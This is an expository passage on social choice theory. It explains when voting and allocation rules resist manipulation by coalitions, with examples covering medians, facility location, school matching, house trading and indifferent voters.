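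The trade depends on how people measure their losses. If A and B added up the distances on the two scales, as if counting city blocks, then (5, 5) would be 10 blocks away from each of them, just like (0, 0), and they would have no reason to lie. If everyone measures distance on two scales in this way and weighs the scales equally, the coordinate-wise median is weakly group strategyproof. Suppose a coalition moves the result by $a$ on the first scale and by $b$ on the second. Some member loses the full $a$ on the first scale and can win back at most $b$ on the second, so she gains only if $b > a$. Likewise, some member, possibly the same one, loses the full $b$ on the second scale and gains only if $a > b$. Both conditions cannot hold, so the coalition cannot make every member better off.

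Unequal weights break this balance, as in the example with $3x-y$ and $-x+3y$. Straight-line distance also breaks it, but for a different reason. A is at her ideal on the second scale and 10 away from it on the first. A small step away from her ideal on the second scale adds almost nothing to her distance, while a small step towards it on the first reduces her distance by nearly the length of the step. A and B therefore both gain if each gives up a little on the scale where they already have their ideal.

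Taking the median on each scale also fails to be group strategyproof when there are three scales, even if everyone measures distance in city blocks and weights the scales equally. Suppose three of five people each want 0 on a different scale and 10 on the other two, while the remaining two people want 0 on all three. Only two people want 10 on any given scale, so all three medians are 0. If the three report 10 on every scale, all three medians become 10, and each of them is 10 away from their ideal outcome instead of 20.

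### When only dictatorship is left

For straight-line distance, no cleverer rule can repair the coordinate-wise median. Tang, Yu and Zhao (2018), in *Characterization of Group-Strategyproof Mechanisms for Facility Location in Strictly Convex Space*, study the choice of a site for one facility, such as a fire station. Each person reports a location and wants the facility as near to it as possible. The theorem has four conditions:

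- The space has at least two dimensions, and the facility and the people can be at any point in it.
- Everyone measures distance with the same norm, and the norm is strictly convex. This means that two different vectors of length 1 always have a sum shorter than 2, so the circles of the norm have no flat sides. Straight-line distance qualifies, as does every $L_p$ norm with $1 < p < \infty$. City-block distance does not, because its circles are diamonds.
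- The rule does not use chance.
- The rule is unanimous: if all reports are the same point, it picks that point.

Under these conditions, every group strategyproof rule is dictatorial. Tang and colleagues use the weak definition of group strategyproofness, so their result also holds under the strong one. Bordes and co-authors had already proved the result for straight-line distance, in work first presented in 1990 and published in 2011.

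The first step of the proof uses strict convexity. Suppose there are two people, and the rule picks a point off the straight segment between their ideal points. Because strict convexity means that circles have no flat sides, some other point is strictly nearer to both ideal points. If both people report that point, unanimity forces the rule to pick it, and both gain. A group strategyproof rule must therefore always pick a point on the segment.

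The last step is to rule out compromises along the segment. Consider a rule that picks person 1's location if it is within 5 of person 2's, and otherwise the point on the segment that is 5 away from person 2. Person 1 cannot gain by lying, because she always gets the nearest point available to her, but person 2 can. If person 1 is at (10, 0) and person 2 is at (0, 0), the result is (5, 0). If person 2 instead reports (−5, 0), the result is (0, 0), his true location. Tang and colleagues show that every such compromise fails for some pair of locations. They extend the result to larger groups by grouping people into two blocs and using induction on the number of people.

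Without unanimity, other rules are also group strategyproof, such as one that always picks the same site. Allowing randomization helps only a little. Tang and colleagues consider unanimous, possibly randomized rules that are translation-invariant, meaning that the result shifts by the same amount when all reports shift together. If such a rule is group strategyproof, the facility is always on the line segment between the locations reported by two fixed people, however many others take part.

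Requiring a rule to resist groups can therefore greatly increase the total distance. If 100 people live in one place and the dictator in another, the facility goes to the dictator, and the total distance is 100 times the minimum. In general, a dictatorship among $n$ people can produce a total of up to $n-1$ times the minimum, and by the theorem no deterministic group strategyproof rule has a better guarantee. For rules that only need to resist individuals, *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (Barak and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives a figure of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, in the plane. The coordinate-wise median never exceeds the minimum total by more than this factor, and no deterministic strategyproof rule has a better guarantee. If only the distance of the person furthest from the facility matters, a dictatorship produces at most twice the minimum, while the coordinate-wise median can produce about 2.41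 times it.

### Who chooses the issues

If voters prefer outcomes closer to their ideal point in straight-line distance, their preferences are single-peaked along any pair of perpendicular axes. A town can therefore vote separately on parks and roads, or on total spending and the difference between the two. In both cases, no individual can gain by misreporting if the median is chosen on each issue. *Voting on multiple issues* (Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi, 2019) argues that choosing the issues well matters a great deal, and that simple majority voting on each keeps its good incentives. Barak and Talgam-Cohen mention their finding that, under certain assumptions about how ideal points are distributed, turning the axes by 45 degrees, which amounts to voting on the total and the difference, can give better results than voting on the original issues.

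The choice of axes also determines which coalitions can gain. With peaks at (10, 0), (0, 10) and (0, 0), the totals are 10, 10 and 0, and the differences are 10, −10 and 0. The median total is 10 and the median difference is 0, so parks and roads each get 5. Honest voting on the new issues gives A and B the result they previously had to lie to get. But now A and C can gain by lying. If both report (5, 0), the median total and the median difference are both 5, so the result is (5, 0). This is 5 away from each of their peaks instead of 7.1, and B is worse off.

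A designer can also put the issues into one package. If the committee in the first example chooses between yes to both motions and no to both, A and B honestly vote for yes to both, which wins by two votes to one. They get the result of their vote trade without lying, and no coalition can make all its members better off by lying in a majority vote between two fixed outcomes. However, nobody can vote for one motion without the other, and whoever draws up the package has a lot of power. For example, if the choice is between no to both and yes to the first motion only, no to both wins by two votes to one.

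### Choosing an interval

Some groups choose an interval, such as the opening hours of a building, the ages that a curriculum covers, or a forecast with a lower and an upper limit. This is again a decision on two scales, one for each endpoint, but the start may not come after the end. Yu assumes that each person has a favourite interval and likes an interval better when one or both of its endpoints move closer to those of the favourite without overshooting. The rules Yu considers use only these favourite intervals.

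When a group votes on an interval, such as opening hours, the natural rule takes the median of the reported starting points and the median of the reported end points. The chosen start never comes after the chosen end. If five people vote on opening hours, at least three want to close at or before the median closing time. Those three also want to open by then, so the median opening time cannot be later. The rule is strategyproof for the same reason as any coordinate-wise median.

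For an odd number of people, the median rule is also efficient, by the same counting argument as for two yes-or-no issues. Suppose somebody proposes to open and close later than the medians. Fewer than half of the people want to open later than the median, and fewer than half want to close later, so at least one person wants neither and would be worse off. Yu proves that no other strategyproof rule is efficient and treats everyone alike. For an even number of people, no rule has all three properties.

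An example with two people shows why. Suppose one wants a building open from 8:00 to 20:00 and the other from 14:00 to 15:00, and the rule takes the earlier of the two opening times and the earlier of the two closing times. The result is 8:00 to 15:00. If the first person cares mainly about the evening and the second mainly about keeping the building shut in the morning, both prefer 14:00 to 20:00. Taking the later time at each end would give them that interval, but two people with the same favourite intervals and the opposite priorities would both prefer 8:00 to 15:00. The rule cannot distinguish the two pairs because it uses only their favourite intervals.

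The same trade between A and B works here. Suppose A wants the building open from 8:00 to 18:00, B from 10:00 to 20:00, and C from 10:00 to 18:00. The median opening and closing times are 10:00 and 18:00. If A and B both report 8:00 to 20:00, those become the building's hours. A gets the early opening she wants but a later closing, and B gets the late closing he wants but an earlier opening. If A cares more about the morning and B more about the evening, both are better off.

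Yu shows that only two kinds of rule prevent all such trades. A *one-sided* rule fixes one endpoint and sets the other from people's reports by a min-max rule, so people vote on only one scale. A *quasi-dictatorial* rule lets a single person choose within fixed limits, such as an opening time between 8:00 and 10:00 and a closing time between 16:00 and 20:00. Yu also uses the weak definition of group strategyproofness. With two or more people, the only group strategyproof rules that treat everyone alike are one-sided generalized medians, and none of them is efficient.

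Yu's theorem allows a wider range of preferences than the theorem about facilities. His proof repeatedly picks people whose weights on the two endpoints make a trade attractive. If everyone were known to care equally about both endpoints and to add up the differences in hours, the median of the endpoints would be weakly group strategyproof, by the city-block argument above. Tang and colleagues do not need to vary the weights, because everyone in their model measures distance in the same way. They do need unanimity, which one-sided rules violate. For example, groups cannot manipulate a rule that always closes a building at 18:00 and opens it at the median of the reported times, but the building closes at 18:00 even if everyone wants it open until 20:00.

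## When resisting individuals also means resisting groups

The median rule on a single scale resists manipulation by groups as well as individuals, while issue-by-issue majority resists only individuals. To explain this difference, several economists have looked for general conditions under which every strategyproof rule is also group strategyproof. Under such conditions, a designer only has to check whether individuals can gain by lying.

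### Rules with at most three possible outcomes

Every strategyproof rule with at most three possible outcomes is also weakly group strategyproof on any domain. Berga and colleagues derive this from a more general theorem, but it also has a direct proof.

Suppose there are three outcomes, $x$, $y$ and $z$. Honest reports give $z$, but a coalition whose members all prefer $y$ to $z$ can get $y$ by misreporting together. Let the members switch from honest reports to the agreed ones one at a time, starting with those who prefer $x$ to $z$. These members rank $z$ last, so if one of them changed the result by switching, she would gain from lying. Strategyproofness rules this out whatever the others report, so the result is still $z$ after they have all switched. The remaining members rank $y$ first, so if one of them changed the result to $y$ by switching, she would also gain from lying. The result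 therefore never becomes $y$, which contradicts the assumption that the coalition can get it.

The argument breaks down in the example of A, B and C, who vote on two issues and so have four possible outcomes. A and B want to move from $(-1,-1)$ to $(1,1)$. If A switches first, the result moves to $(-1,1)$, which is A's worst outcome and B's favourite. If B then switches too, the result moves from his favourite to $(1,1)$. Neither gains from their own switch, so strategyproofness allows both switches, yet together they leave A and B better off than at the start.

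In *Group strategy-proof social choice functions* (2008), Barberà extends the result to more outcomes. Suppose a rule has $k$ possible outcomes and its choice depends only on how people rank those outcomes. If no coalition of up to $k-2$ people can manipulate it, no larger coalition can either. With four possible outcomes, a designer therefore has to check only individuals and pairs.

### Sequential inclusion

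The proof for three outcomes works because the members of the coalition can switch in a suitable order. In 2010 Berga and colleagues turned this idea into a condition on profiles, which they call **sequential inclusion**. Take two outcomes $y$ and $z$, and let $S(R; y, z)$ be the set of people who strictly prefer $y$ to $z$. For two people $i$ and $j$ in this set, say that $i$ can go before $j$ if

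$$\{x : z \, R_i \, x\} \ \subseteq \ \{x : y \, P_j \, x\}.$$

In words, $j$ prefers $y$ to every outcome that $i$ likes no better than $z$. A profile satisfies sequential inclusion if two conditions hold for every choice of $y$ and $z$. First, of any two people in $S(R; y, z)$, at least one can go before the other. Second, there is no cycle of people in which each can go before the next but the next cannot go before them.

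If every profile in a domain satisfies this condition, every strategyproof rule on the domain is weakly group strategyproof. To see why, suppose again that a coalition wants to move the result from $z$ to $y$. The condition guarantees that some member can go before all the others. When she switches to the agreed report, she must like the new result no better than $z$, since otherwise she would have gained by lying. All the others therefore still prefer $y$ to the new result. The condition applies again, with the new result in place of $z$, so one of them can go next. Eventually, the only member left prefers $y$ to the current result and can get it by lying, which a strategyproof rule does not allow.

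Single-peaked profiles satisfy the condition. Suppose the options are the levels 1 to 4. Person 1 ranks them 1, 2, 3, 4 and person 2 ranks them 2, 3, 4, 1, so both prefer level 2 to level 3. The levels that person 1 likes no better than level 3 are 3 and 4, and person 2 likes both of these less than level 2, so person 1 can go first. Person 2 cannot, because he likes level 1 less than level 3, while level 1 is person 1's favourite. In general, people who prefer $y$ to some higher level $z$ all like every level above $z$ less than $z$. They differ only in how many of the lowest levels they also like less than $z$, and the person with the fewest can go first.

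The profile of A and B does not satisfy the condition. Let $y = (1,1)$ and $z = (-1,-1)$. A's favourite is $(1,-1)$ and B's is $(-1,1)$. Each ranks the other's favourite below $z$, so neither can go before the other.

Sequential inclusion is sufficient but not necessary. If people may rank four or more outcomes in any way, the domain contains profiles like that of A and B, which violate it. But by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, the only strategyproof rules on this domain with at least three possible outcomes are dictatorships, and with strict rankings no coalition can manipulate a dictatorship. Barberà's slides give a partial converse: if every strategyproof rule is group strategyproof on a domain and on every smaller domain formed by removing some people's admissible preferences, then every profile in the domain satisfies sequential inclusion.

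A and B show that a rule can resist individuals without resisting groups. Suppose C always votes no on both issues, and A and B each have only two possible preferences, their own and one that favours yes on both. Issue-by-issue majority is strategyproof on this small domain, but A and B can still manipulate it together.

Berga and colleagues also found a weaker condition, indirect sequential inclusion, that covers the unrestricted domain and some mixed domains. In one mixed domain, some people have single-peaked preferences and others have single-dipped ones, which means they like options more the further those options are from a worst point. A town choosing a site for a music venue may have residents of both kinds. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) shows that every strategyproof rule on this domain first uses the reported peaks to narrow the choice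 to at most two sites, then uses the reported dips to decide between them. All these rules are also group strategyproof.

Vannucci (2019) shows in *Unimodal Domains, Anti-Exchange Properties, and Coalitional Strategy-Proofness of Voting Rules* that the equivalence also extends beyond straight lines to preferences with a single peak on trees (such as a road network without loops) and on many other networks.

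### Rich domains

Sequential inclusion applies to one profile at a time, so shrinking the domain can only make it easier to satisfy. Le Breton and Zaporozhets (2007), in *On the Equivalence of Coalitional and Individual Strategy-Proofness Properties*, instead require the domain to be large enough. They assume that everyone has the same set of admissible preferences and that, for every possible outcome, at least one of these preferences ranks it strictly first.

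Roughly, such a domain is **rich** if, whenever an admissible preference ranks $y$ above $x$, another admissible preference has $y$ as its unique favourite and ranks $x$ above every other outcome that the first preference ranked level with or below $x$. On a rich domain, strategyproofness implies weak group strategyproofness.

Suppose honest reports give $x$, but a coalition can misreport to get $y$, which all its members prefer to $x$. We replace each member's true preference with the one that the richness condition guarantees.

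- Start from the honest profile and make the replacements one at a time. Since $x$ has lost no ground in anybody's ranking, a strategyproof rule must keep choosing $x$.
- Start instead from the coalition's joint misreport and make the same replacements. Each member now has $y$ as her favourite, so a strategyproof rule must keep choosing $y$. Otherwise she could get it back by returning to the misreport.

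Both routes end at the same profile, so the rule would have to choose both $x$ and $y$ there, which is impossible.

Separable preferences on two issues fail the test. Suppose voter A ranks $(1,1)$ above $(-1,-1)$, and $(-1,-1)$ above $(-1,1)$, where $1$ means yes and $-1$ means no. The test then requires an admissible preference that puts $(1,1)$ first and still ranks $(-1,-1)$ above $(-1,1)$. No such preference exists, because anyone with separable preferences who ranks $(1,1)$ first must rank $(-1,-1)$ last.

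Le Breton and Zaporozhets apply their theorem to how a society should divide a fixed budget among several public goods, a problem for which the economist Lin Zhou proved an impossibility theorem in 1991. They show that the domain is rich, so every strategyproof rule also resists manipulation by groups, and then use this stronger property to prove a slightly weaker version of Zhou's result. The equivalence of the two properties can thus leave few acceptable rules, as it does on the unrestricted domain.

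### Preference reversal

When a change in people's preferences moves the result from $a$ to $b$, one might expect that somebody has switched from preferring $a$ to preferring $b$. The economist Kfir Eliaz introduced this requirement in 2004 as **preference reversal**. Formally, if a rule picks $a$ at one profile and $b$ at another, at least one person whose preference differs between the two must like $a$ at least as much as $b$ in the first and $b$ at least as much as $a$ in the second.

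*Preference Reversal and Group Strategy-Proofness* (Berga and Moreno, 2020) proves that every rule satisfying preference reversal is group strategyproof. If a coalition changes the result from $a$ to $b$ by lying, only its members have changed their reports. By preference reversal, one of them truly likes $a$ at least as much as $b$, so she has not gained. The converse holds for rules with at most three possible outcomes but not in general. A rule with four outcomes and two people is a counterexample. Each person has only two possible rankings, written from best to worst.

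| | Person 2 ranks d, b, a, c | Person 2 ranks b, c, a, d |
|---|---|---|
| **Person 1 ranks a, c, b, d** | a | c |
| **Person 1 ranks d, a, b, c** | d | b |

The two people cannot manipulate this rule, either alone or together. When the result is a, b or d, at least one of them has their favourite, and the other can only do worse by misreporting alone. When the result is c, person 1 prefers only a to it and person 2 prefers only b, and neither can get their preferred result by misreporting alone. Now suppose both rankings change and the result moves from a to b. Person 1 still prefers a to b, and person 2 still prefers b to a.

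Rao, Basile and Rao (2021), in *On the relation between Preference Reversal and Strategy-Proofness*, identify exactly which part of preference reversal a group strategyproof rule must satisfy. If some people change their reports and the outcome changes from $a$ to $b$, at least one of them must like $a$ at least as much as $b$ in the first profile. By the same reasoning in reverse, at least one of them, not necessarily the same person, must like $b$ at least as much as $a$ in the second.

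They also show that strategyproofness alone implies full preference reversal if each person's set of admissible preferences is *complete*. Suppose two preferences in the set do not reverse $a$ and $b$. Completeness then requires a third that ranks $a$ strictly above everything $a$ equalled or beat in the first, and $b$ strictly above everything $b$ equalled or beat in the second. The sets of all preferences and of all single-peaked preferences are complete. Person 1's two rankings above are not, because completeness would require her to have a further ranking such as a, b, c, d. If she had it, strategyproofness would force the result to be a when person 2 reports d, b, a, c and b when he reports b, c, a, d. But if his true ranking were the first, he would prefer b to a and so would report the second. Therefore no strategyproof rule can extend the table to a complete domain.

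### Rules that assign private goods

When a rule assigns houses, jobs or school places, each person usually cares only about what she receives, so the weak and strong conditions differ even if nobody is indifferent between two houses. Suppose three people are assigned three houses, and person 1 picks first. If she lists her second and third choices in alphabetical order, person 2 picks next, and otherwise person 3 does. Nobody can gain alone. But person 1 can misreport the order of her second and third choices so that person 2 picks before person 3, and she still gets her favourite. The rule is therefore weakly but not strongly group strategyproof.

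Person 1 is "bossy" in this example. For private goods, non-bossiness means that nobody can change what others get without changing what she gets herself:

$$f_i(R'_i, R_{-i}) = f_i(R) \quad \Longrightarrow \quad f(R'_i, R_{-i}) = f(R),$$

where $f_i(R)$ is what person $i$ receives. Mark Satterthwaite and Hugo Sonnenschein introduced the property in 1981. A related condition, named after the economist Eric Maskin, concerns changes in preferences. A rule is **Maskin monotonic** if it keeps choosing an allocation whenever, in each person's new ranking, her own assignment still beats everything it beat before.

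If people may rank what they can receive in any strict order, three properties are equivalent: strong group strategyproofness, strategyproofness together with non-bossiness, and Maskin monotonicity. The proof shows that each property implies the next and that the last implies the first.

Strong group strategyproofness implies non-bossiness. Suppose a rule is bossy, so that person $i$ can change her report and keep her own house but give $j$ a different one. If $j$ prefers the new house, the pair can manipulate the rule at the original profile by making this change. If $j$ prefers the old house, they can manipulate it at the new profile by reversing the change. In both cases $j$ gains and $i$ keeps the same house, which strong group strategyproofness forbids.

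*From strategyproofness and non-bossiness to Maskin monotonicity.* We change people's rankings one at a time. Suppose $i$ has house $h$, and her new ranking keeps $h$ above every house she ranked below it before. If the rule now gave her another house $h'$, strategyproofness under her old ranking would imply that she preferred $h$ to $h'$. She would still prefer $h$ under the new ranking and could get it by reporting the old one, which contradicts strategyproofness. She therefore keeps $h$, and by non-bossiness everybody else keeps their house too.

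In this house allocation setting, Maskin monotonicity implies strong group strategyproofness. Suppose a coalition's joint misreport changes the allocation from $x$ to $y$ and leaves no member worse off. Now let every member rank her house in $y$ first and her house in $x$ second, or just first if they are the same house. Everyone's house in $x$ still ranks above everything it ranked above in the honest profile, so the rule must choose $x$. Everyone's house in $y$ also still ranks above everything it ranked above in the misreported profile, so the rule must choose $y$. Hence $x = y$, and no member has gained.

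The first step uses only pairs, and strategyproofness concerns only individuals. Therefore, if no individual or pair can manipulate a rule in the strong sense, no larger coalition can either.

The last step needs a domain that contains the special rankings. Takamiya (2006), in *Domains of social choice functions on which coalition strategy-proofness and Maskin monotonicity*, gives conditions under which strong group strategyproofness and Maskin monotonicity coincide, and these conditions hold on what Takamiya calls essentially strict domains. On such a domain, the outcomes are divided into fixed sets for each person. She is indifferent between outcomes in the same set and may rank the sets in any strict order. For any two outcomes, at least one person must also care which of them occurs. In a housing problem, each set consists of the allocations that give her a particular house. If the domain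 contains only some of these rankings, the equivalence may fail.

Restrictions on which allocations are feasible matter less. Root and Ahn (2023), in *Local Priority Mechanisms*, find that strong group strategyproofness and Maskin monotonicity are equivalent under any such restriction, as long as each person may hold any strict ranking of the objects. For example, no two people may share a house, or each school may have a limited number of places.

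In *Group Strategy-Proofness in private good economies*, Barberà, Berga and Moreno trace the equivalence between strategyproofness and weak group strategyproofness to a structure shared by well-known rules for matching, division, cost sharing, house allocation and auctions.

### Top trading cycles

In 1974 Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf studied a market in which each person owns one house and may want to swap it. They credited David Gale with the procedure now known as top trading cycles. Each person points to the owner of her favourite house. Since there are finitely many people, at least one cycle must form. Everyone in a cycle takes the house of the person she points to and leaves. Those who remain then point again, choosing among the houses that are left.

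Suppose four people have these rankings.

| Person | Owns | Ranking, best first | Receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b, c, a, d | b |
| 2 | b | a, c, b, d | a |
| 3 | c | a, d, c, b | d |
| 4 | d | a, c, d, b | c |

In the first round, person 1 points to person 2 and everybody else points to person 1. Persons 1 and 2 form a cycle, swap houses and leave. In the second round, persons 3 and 4 point to each other and swap too, though both would have preferred house a.

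Suppose the members of a coalition misreport together and none of them ends up worse off. Persons 1 and 2 get their favourites when everyone is honest. Suppose person 1 leaves no later than person 2. If she is honest, she points to person 2 until she leaves, so she gets house b. If she belongs to the coalition, she must also get house b, or she would be worse off. Either way, she and person 2 leave in the same cycle. By the same reasoning, person 2 gets house a, so the two of them swap as before. The argument is the same if person 2 leaves first. Only c and d are left for persons 3 and 4, and honest reports already give each of them the one they prefer, so nobody can gain.

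In larger markets, the same argument applies to the cycles of each round in turn. Top trading cycles is therefore strongly group strategyproof when rankings are strict. Person 1 could get house a for person 3 by pointing to him in the first round, but she would end up with c instead of b.

Charles Bird proved in 1984 that top trading cycles is group strategyproof. Takamiya later showed that it is the only strongly group strategyproof rule that can produce every allocation and never gives anybody a house she likes less than her own. Doi and colleagues find that this remains true even if the rule only has to prevent obvious group manipulations.

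### Deferred acceptance

Unlike the houses in this market, schools often give some students priority, such as children who live nearby. Many school systems use deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Each student applies to her favourite school. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, up to its capacity, and rejects the rest. Rejected students apply to their next choice, and a school may replace students it had kept with new applicants who have higher priority. The procedure ends when no rejected student has a school left to apply to.

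The result is stable, meaning that no student misses out on a school she prefers while a student with lower priority gets a place there. Lester Dubins and David Freedman proved in 1981 that no coalition on the proposing side, here the students, can misreport so that all its members strictly gain. The rule is thus weakly group strategyproof for the students. It is not strongly group strategyproof, because a student can sometimes misreport to help others without making herself worse off.

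Suppose schools a, b and c have one place each. Student 1 likes b best and then a, student 2 likes a best and then b, and student 3 likes a best and then c. School a gives priority to student 1, then 3, then 2. School b gives priority to student 2, then 1, then 3.

If everyone is honest, students 2 and 3 both apply to a, which rejects student 2. She applies to b, which drops student 1. Student 1 applies to a, which drops student 3, and student 3 goes to c. Students 1 and 2 end up with their second choices. If student 3 applies to c first, students 1 and 2 both get their first choices and student 3 still gets c. All three students can therefore manipulate the rule in the strong sense, and so can the pair of students 1 and 3.

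The better allocation is not stable, because student 3 prefers a to c and has priority over student 2 at a. When students report honestly, students 1 and 2 miss their favourites because of student 3's claim to a, even though student 3 does not benefit from it.

The guarantee also does not cover the receiving side when its members have preferences. Suppose two doctors apply to two hospitals with one post each. Doctor 1 prefers hospital 1 and doctor 2 prefers hospital 2, but each hospital prefers the other doctor. Deferred acceptance with the doctors proposing gives both doctors their favourites. If hospital 1 claims that only doctor 2 is acceptable, it rejects doctor 1, who applies to hospital 2. Hospital 2 then drops doctor 2, who goes to hospital 1, so both hospitals get their favourites. Alvin Roth proved in 1982 that no stable rule is strategyproof for everyone on both sides.

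Mandal (2023), in *Equivalence between individual and group strategy-proofness under stability*, shows that if every member of a coalition strictly gains by manipulating deferred acceptance in a one-to-one market, they are all on the receiving side. Such a manipulation leaves no one on the receiving side worse off and no one on the proposing side better off. It also leaves the same people unmatched, so no one who is unmatched under honest reports can gain.

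Mandal also proves that a stable rule for a one-to-one market is strategyproof exactly when it is weakly group strategyproof, provided the preference domain on at least one side is rich enough. The domain is rich enough if, for example, everyone on that side may hold any strict ranking. The theorem does not extend to markets where colleges admit several students each.

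## Strong group strategyproofness and indifferent members

Student 3 in the school example could help two other students and still get the same result. When a group makes one decision for everybody, a member who does not care which option wins is in the same position.

Suppose three people choose between x and y by simple majority, and a tie goes to x. Voter 1 prefers x, voter 2 prefers y, and voter 3 is indifferent and abstains. The vote is tied, so x wins. If voter 3 votes for y instead, y wins by two votes to one. Voter 2 is better off and voter 3 is no worse off, so majority voting violates strong group strategyproofness.

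The weak condition still holds, as in the vote between spending levels of 3 and 8, because people who all prefer y already vote for it.

### Which two-option rules survive

Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2010), in *Group strategy-proof social choice functions with binary ranges and arbitrary domains*, study rules that choose between two outcomes, x and y, when each person may prefer either one or be indifferent. They find that with three or more people, only veto rules meet the strong condition. Under a veto rule, one outcome, say x, wins whenever at least one person prefers it, and y wins if somebody prefers y and nobody prefers x. If everyone is indifferent, the rule may pick either.

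A strongly group strategyproof rule must ignore the reports of indifferent people whenever the others disagree. Suppose that some people prefer x, others prefer y, and an indifferent person could change the result by reporting a different preference. If the result is x, she and the supporters of y can manipulate the rule together, and if it is y, she and the supporters of x can.

With three voters and two options, strong group strategyproofness almost fully determines the rule. Suppose x wins when voter 1 prefers x, voter 2 prefers y and voter 3 is indifferent.

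- Voter 3's report cannot matter, so x also wins if voter 3 reports y. Voter 1 then beats the other two alone.
- Voters 1 and 3 now disagree, so voter 2's report cannot matter either, and x still wins if voter 2 switches to x.
- Voters 2 and 3 now disagree, so voter 1 can switch to y without changing the result. Voter 2 then beats the other two alone.
- Two more steps of the same kind show that voter 3 can also beat the other two alone.

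One supporter of x therefore always defeats two supporters of y. If nobody prefers x and somebody prefers y, then y must win, because otherwise the three could jointly submit reports that produce y, making someone better off and nobody worse off. If we had started by supposing that y wins, the same steps would have given supporters of y the veto.

In an assembly of 1,001 people, a veto rule lets one person who prefers x override 1,000 who prefer y.

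With only two people, one more type of rule is strongly group strategyproof, in which person 1 decides, and person 2 decides if person 1 is indifferent. With three people this rule fails, because an indifferent person 1 can side with whichever of the other two would have lost. A dictatorship that picks x whenever the dictator is indifferent fails even with two people, because an indifferent dictator can report a preference for y to help another person who prefers y.

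No rule with three or more possible outcomes is strongly group strategyproof when at least three people may hold any preferences, including ties. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, such a rule must be a dictatorship if no individual can gain by misreporting. Suppose the dictator likes outcomes x and y equally and better than everything else, while a second person prefers x to y and a third prefers y to x. Whichever of the two the rule picks, the dictator can get the other by ranking it alone at the top, which benefits the second or third person and leaves the dictator no worse off.

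Barberà and colleagues also consider a compromise, under which a manipulation counts only if every member of the coalition misreports. In the abstainer example, voter 2 already votes for y and has nothing to change, so the pair's manipulation does not count. But if there is a third option that can never win, voter 2 can misreport her opinion of it while still backing y, and the manipulation counts again. The compromise is equivalent to the strong condition as long as each person has at least two admissible rankings with x above y and at least two with y above x.

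### What the weak condition allows

Far more two-option rules satisfy the weak condition, because it is equivalent to strategyproofness when there are at most three possible outcomes. Essentially, a rule meets it if the winning option still wins whenever it loses no supporters and the other option gains none, provided that people who remain indifferent do not change their reports.

Basile, Rao and Bhaskara Rao (2020), in *The structure of two-valued strategy-proof social choice functions with indifference*, give a formula that generates all these rules. If nobody is ever indifferent, a rule can be defined by listing the winning coalitions, the groups whose support is enough for x. With indifference, the list must be ordered. Each entry pairs a set of indifferent voters with a family of winning coalitions among the rest, and the first entry that yields a decision determines the outcome. In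 the simplest case the entries are single people, and the first person on the list who is not indifferent decides. *Sequential unanimity voting rules for binary social choice*, a 2024 paper on rules that treat the two options alike, likewise adds a fallback rule, because winning coalitions may not determine a result once voters can be indifferent.

Some of these rules depend on how voters rank an alternative that can never win. In an example by Basile and colleagues, only a and b can win, and there is a third alternative, c. If voter 1 prefers one of a and b to the other, her choice wins. If she is indifferent between them, b wins when she ranks c above both, and voter 2 decides when she ranks c below both. No voter can gain by misreporting alone. But if voter 1 is indifferent and ranks c first, while voter 2 prefers a, voter 1 can make a win instead of b by claiming to rank c last.

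### Target rules with a default

On a single scale, someone who does not care about the level can help others in the same way as the resident with a flat top. Suppose four people have peaks at 2, 3, 8 and 9, a fifth does not care about the level, and the rule takes the median of the stated peaks, or the lower of the two middle ones. If the fifth person states no peak, the result is 3. If they report a peak at 10, the median rises to 8, which the people at 8 and 9 both prefer.

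De and colleagues study this mix of single-peaked and completely indifferent people and find that one family of rules survives, the **target rules with a default**. The designer fixes a target $t$ and a default $d$ in advance. If $\underline{p}$ and $\overline{p}$ are the lowest and highest peaks among the people who care, the rule is

$$f(R) = \begin{cases} \text{med}\{\underline{p},\, t,\, \overline{p}\} & \text{if at least one person cares,} \\ d & \text{if nobody does.} \end{cases}$$

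When at least one person is not indifferent, this rule is the median rule with all the phantoms at the target. With a target of 6 and peaks at 2, 3, 8 and 9, the result is 6 whatever the fifth person reports. If the peaks were 7, 8 and 9, an indifferent person could lower the result from 7 to 6 by reporting a peak at 6, but that would hurt everyone who cares, so no coalition would benefit.

The theorem applies to three or more people and has two axioms. Every level must be attainable at some profile, and no coalition of one or two people may manipulate the rule in the strong sense. De and colleagues show that these axioms imply that the rule is efficient, treats people alike and depends only on their peaks.

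The proof again uses the abstainer. Suppose one person's peak is at the bottom of the scale and another's is at the top. If a third person's report could change the result, one of the two would gain by recruiting her when she is indifferent. So her report cannot matter, and the rule must pick the same level at all such profiles. That level is the target, and the remaining steps extend the rule to other profiles. Each step needs at most two people, typically one with a strict preference and one who is indifferent, so ruling out manipulation by pairs is enough.

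The rules that pick the lowest or the highest peak are target rules with the target at one end of the scale. The ordinary median is not a target rule, and neither is the rule that picks the second-lowest of five peaks. A veto rule is the two-option counterpart of a target rule, since the group leaves the target only if everyone who cares wants to leave it in the same direction. If a target rule has its target at 6 and 100 people have peaks at 9, one person with a peak at 5 keeps the result at 6.

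With two people, a rule that picks person 1's peak if she has one, and person 2's otherwise, also satisfies both axioms. It fails with three people, as in the two-option case.

The theorem no longer holds if the axiom is relaxed to the weak condition, even when that condition covers coalitions of every size. The rule that lets person 2 choose between 0 and 1 when person 1 does not care meets the weak condition and can produce every level. But it is not efficient, because person 2 can be the only one who cares and prefer a level between 0 and 1. The rule also treats people unequally and depends on more than their peaks.

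A designer can narrow the set of possible rules by requiring efficiency directly. De and colleagues prove that every efficient and strategyproof rule in this setting depends only on agents' peaks and is weakly group strategyproof. The median of the stated peaks is one such rule, so a group that requires only weak group strategyproofness can still use it.

### Assigning objects when people have ties

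When a rule assigns houses or school places and people may be indifferent between some of them, the strong condition conflicts with efficiency. Ehlers (2002), in *Coalitional strategy-proof house allocation*, identifies the largest set of preferences that includes all strict rankings and on which the condition and efficiency are compatible. On this set, people may be indifferent only at the bottom of their ranking. Such ties are fairly harmless because someone who is indifferent among all the remaining houses can choose last and be no worse off, which leaves the others more choice.

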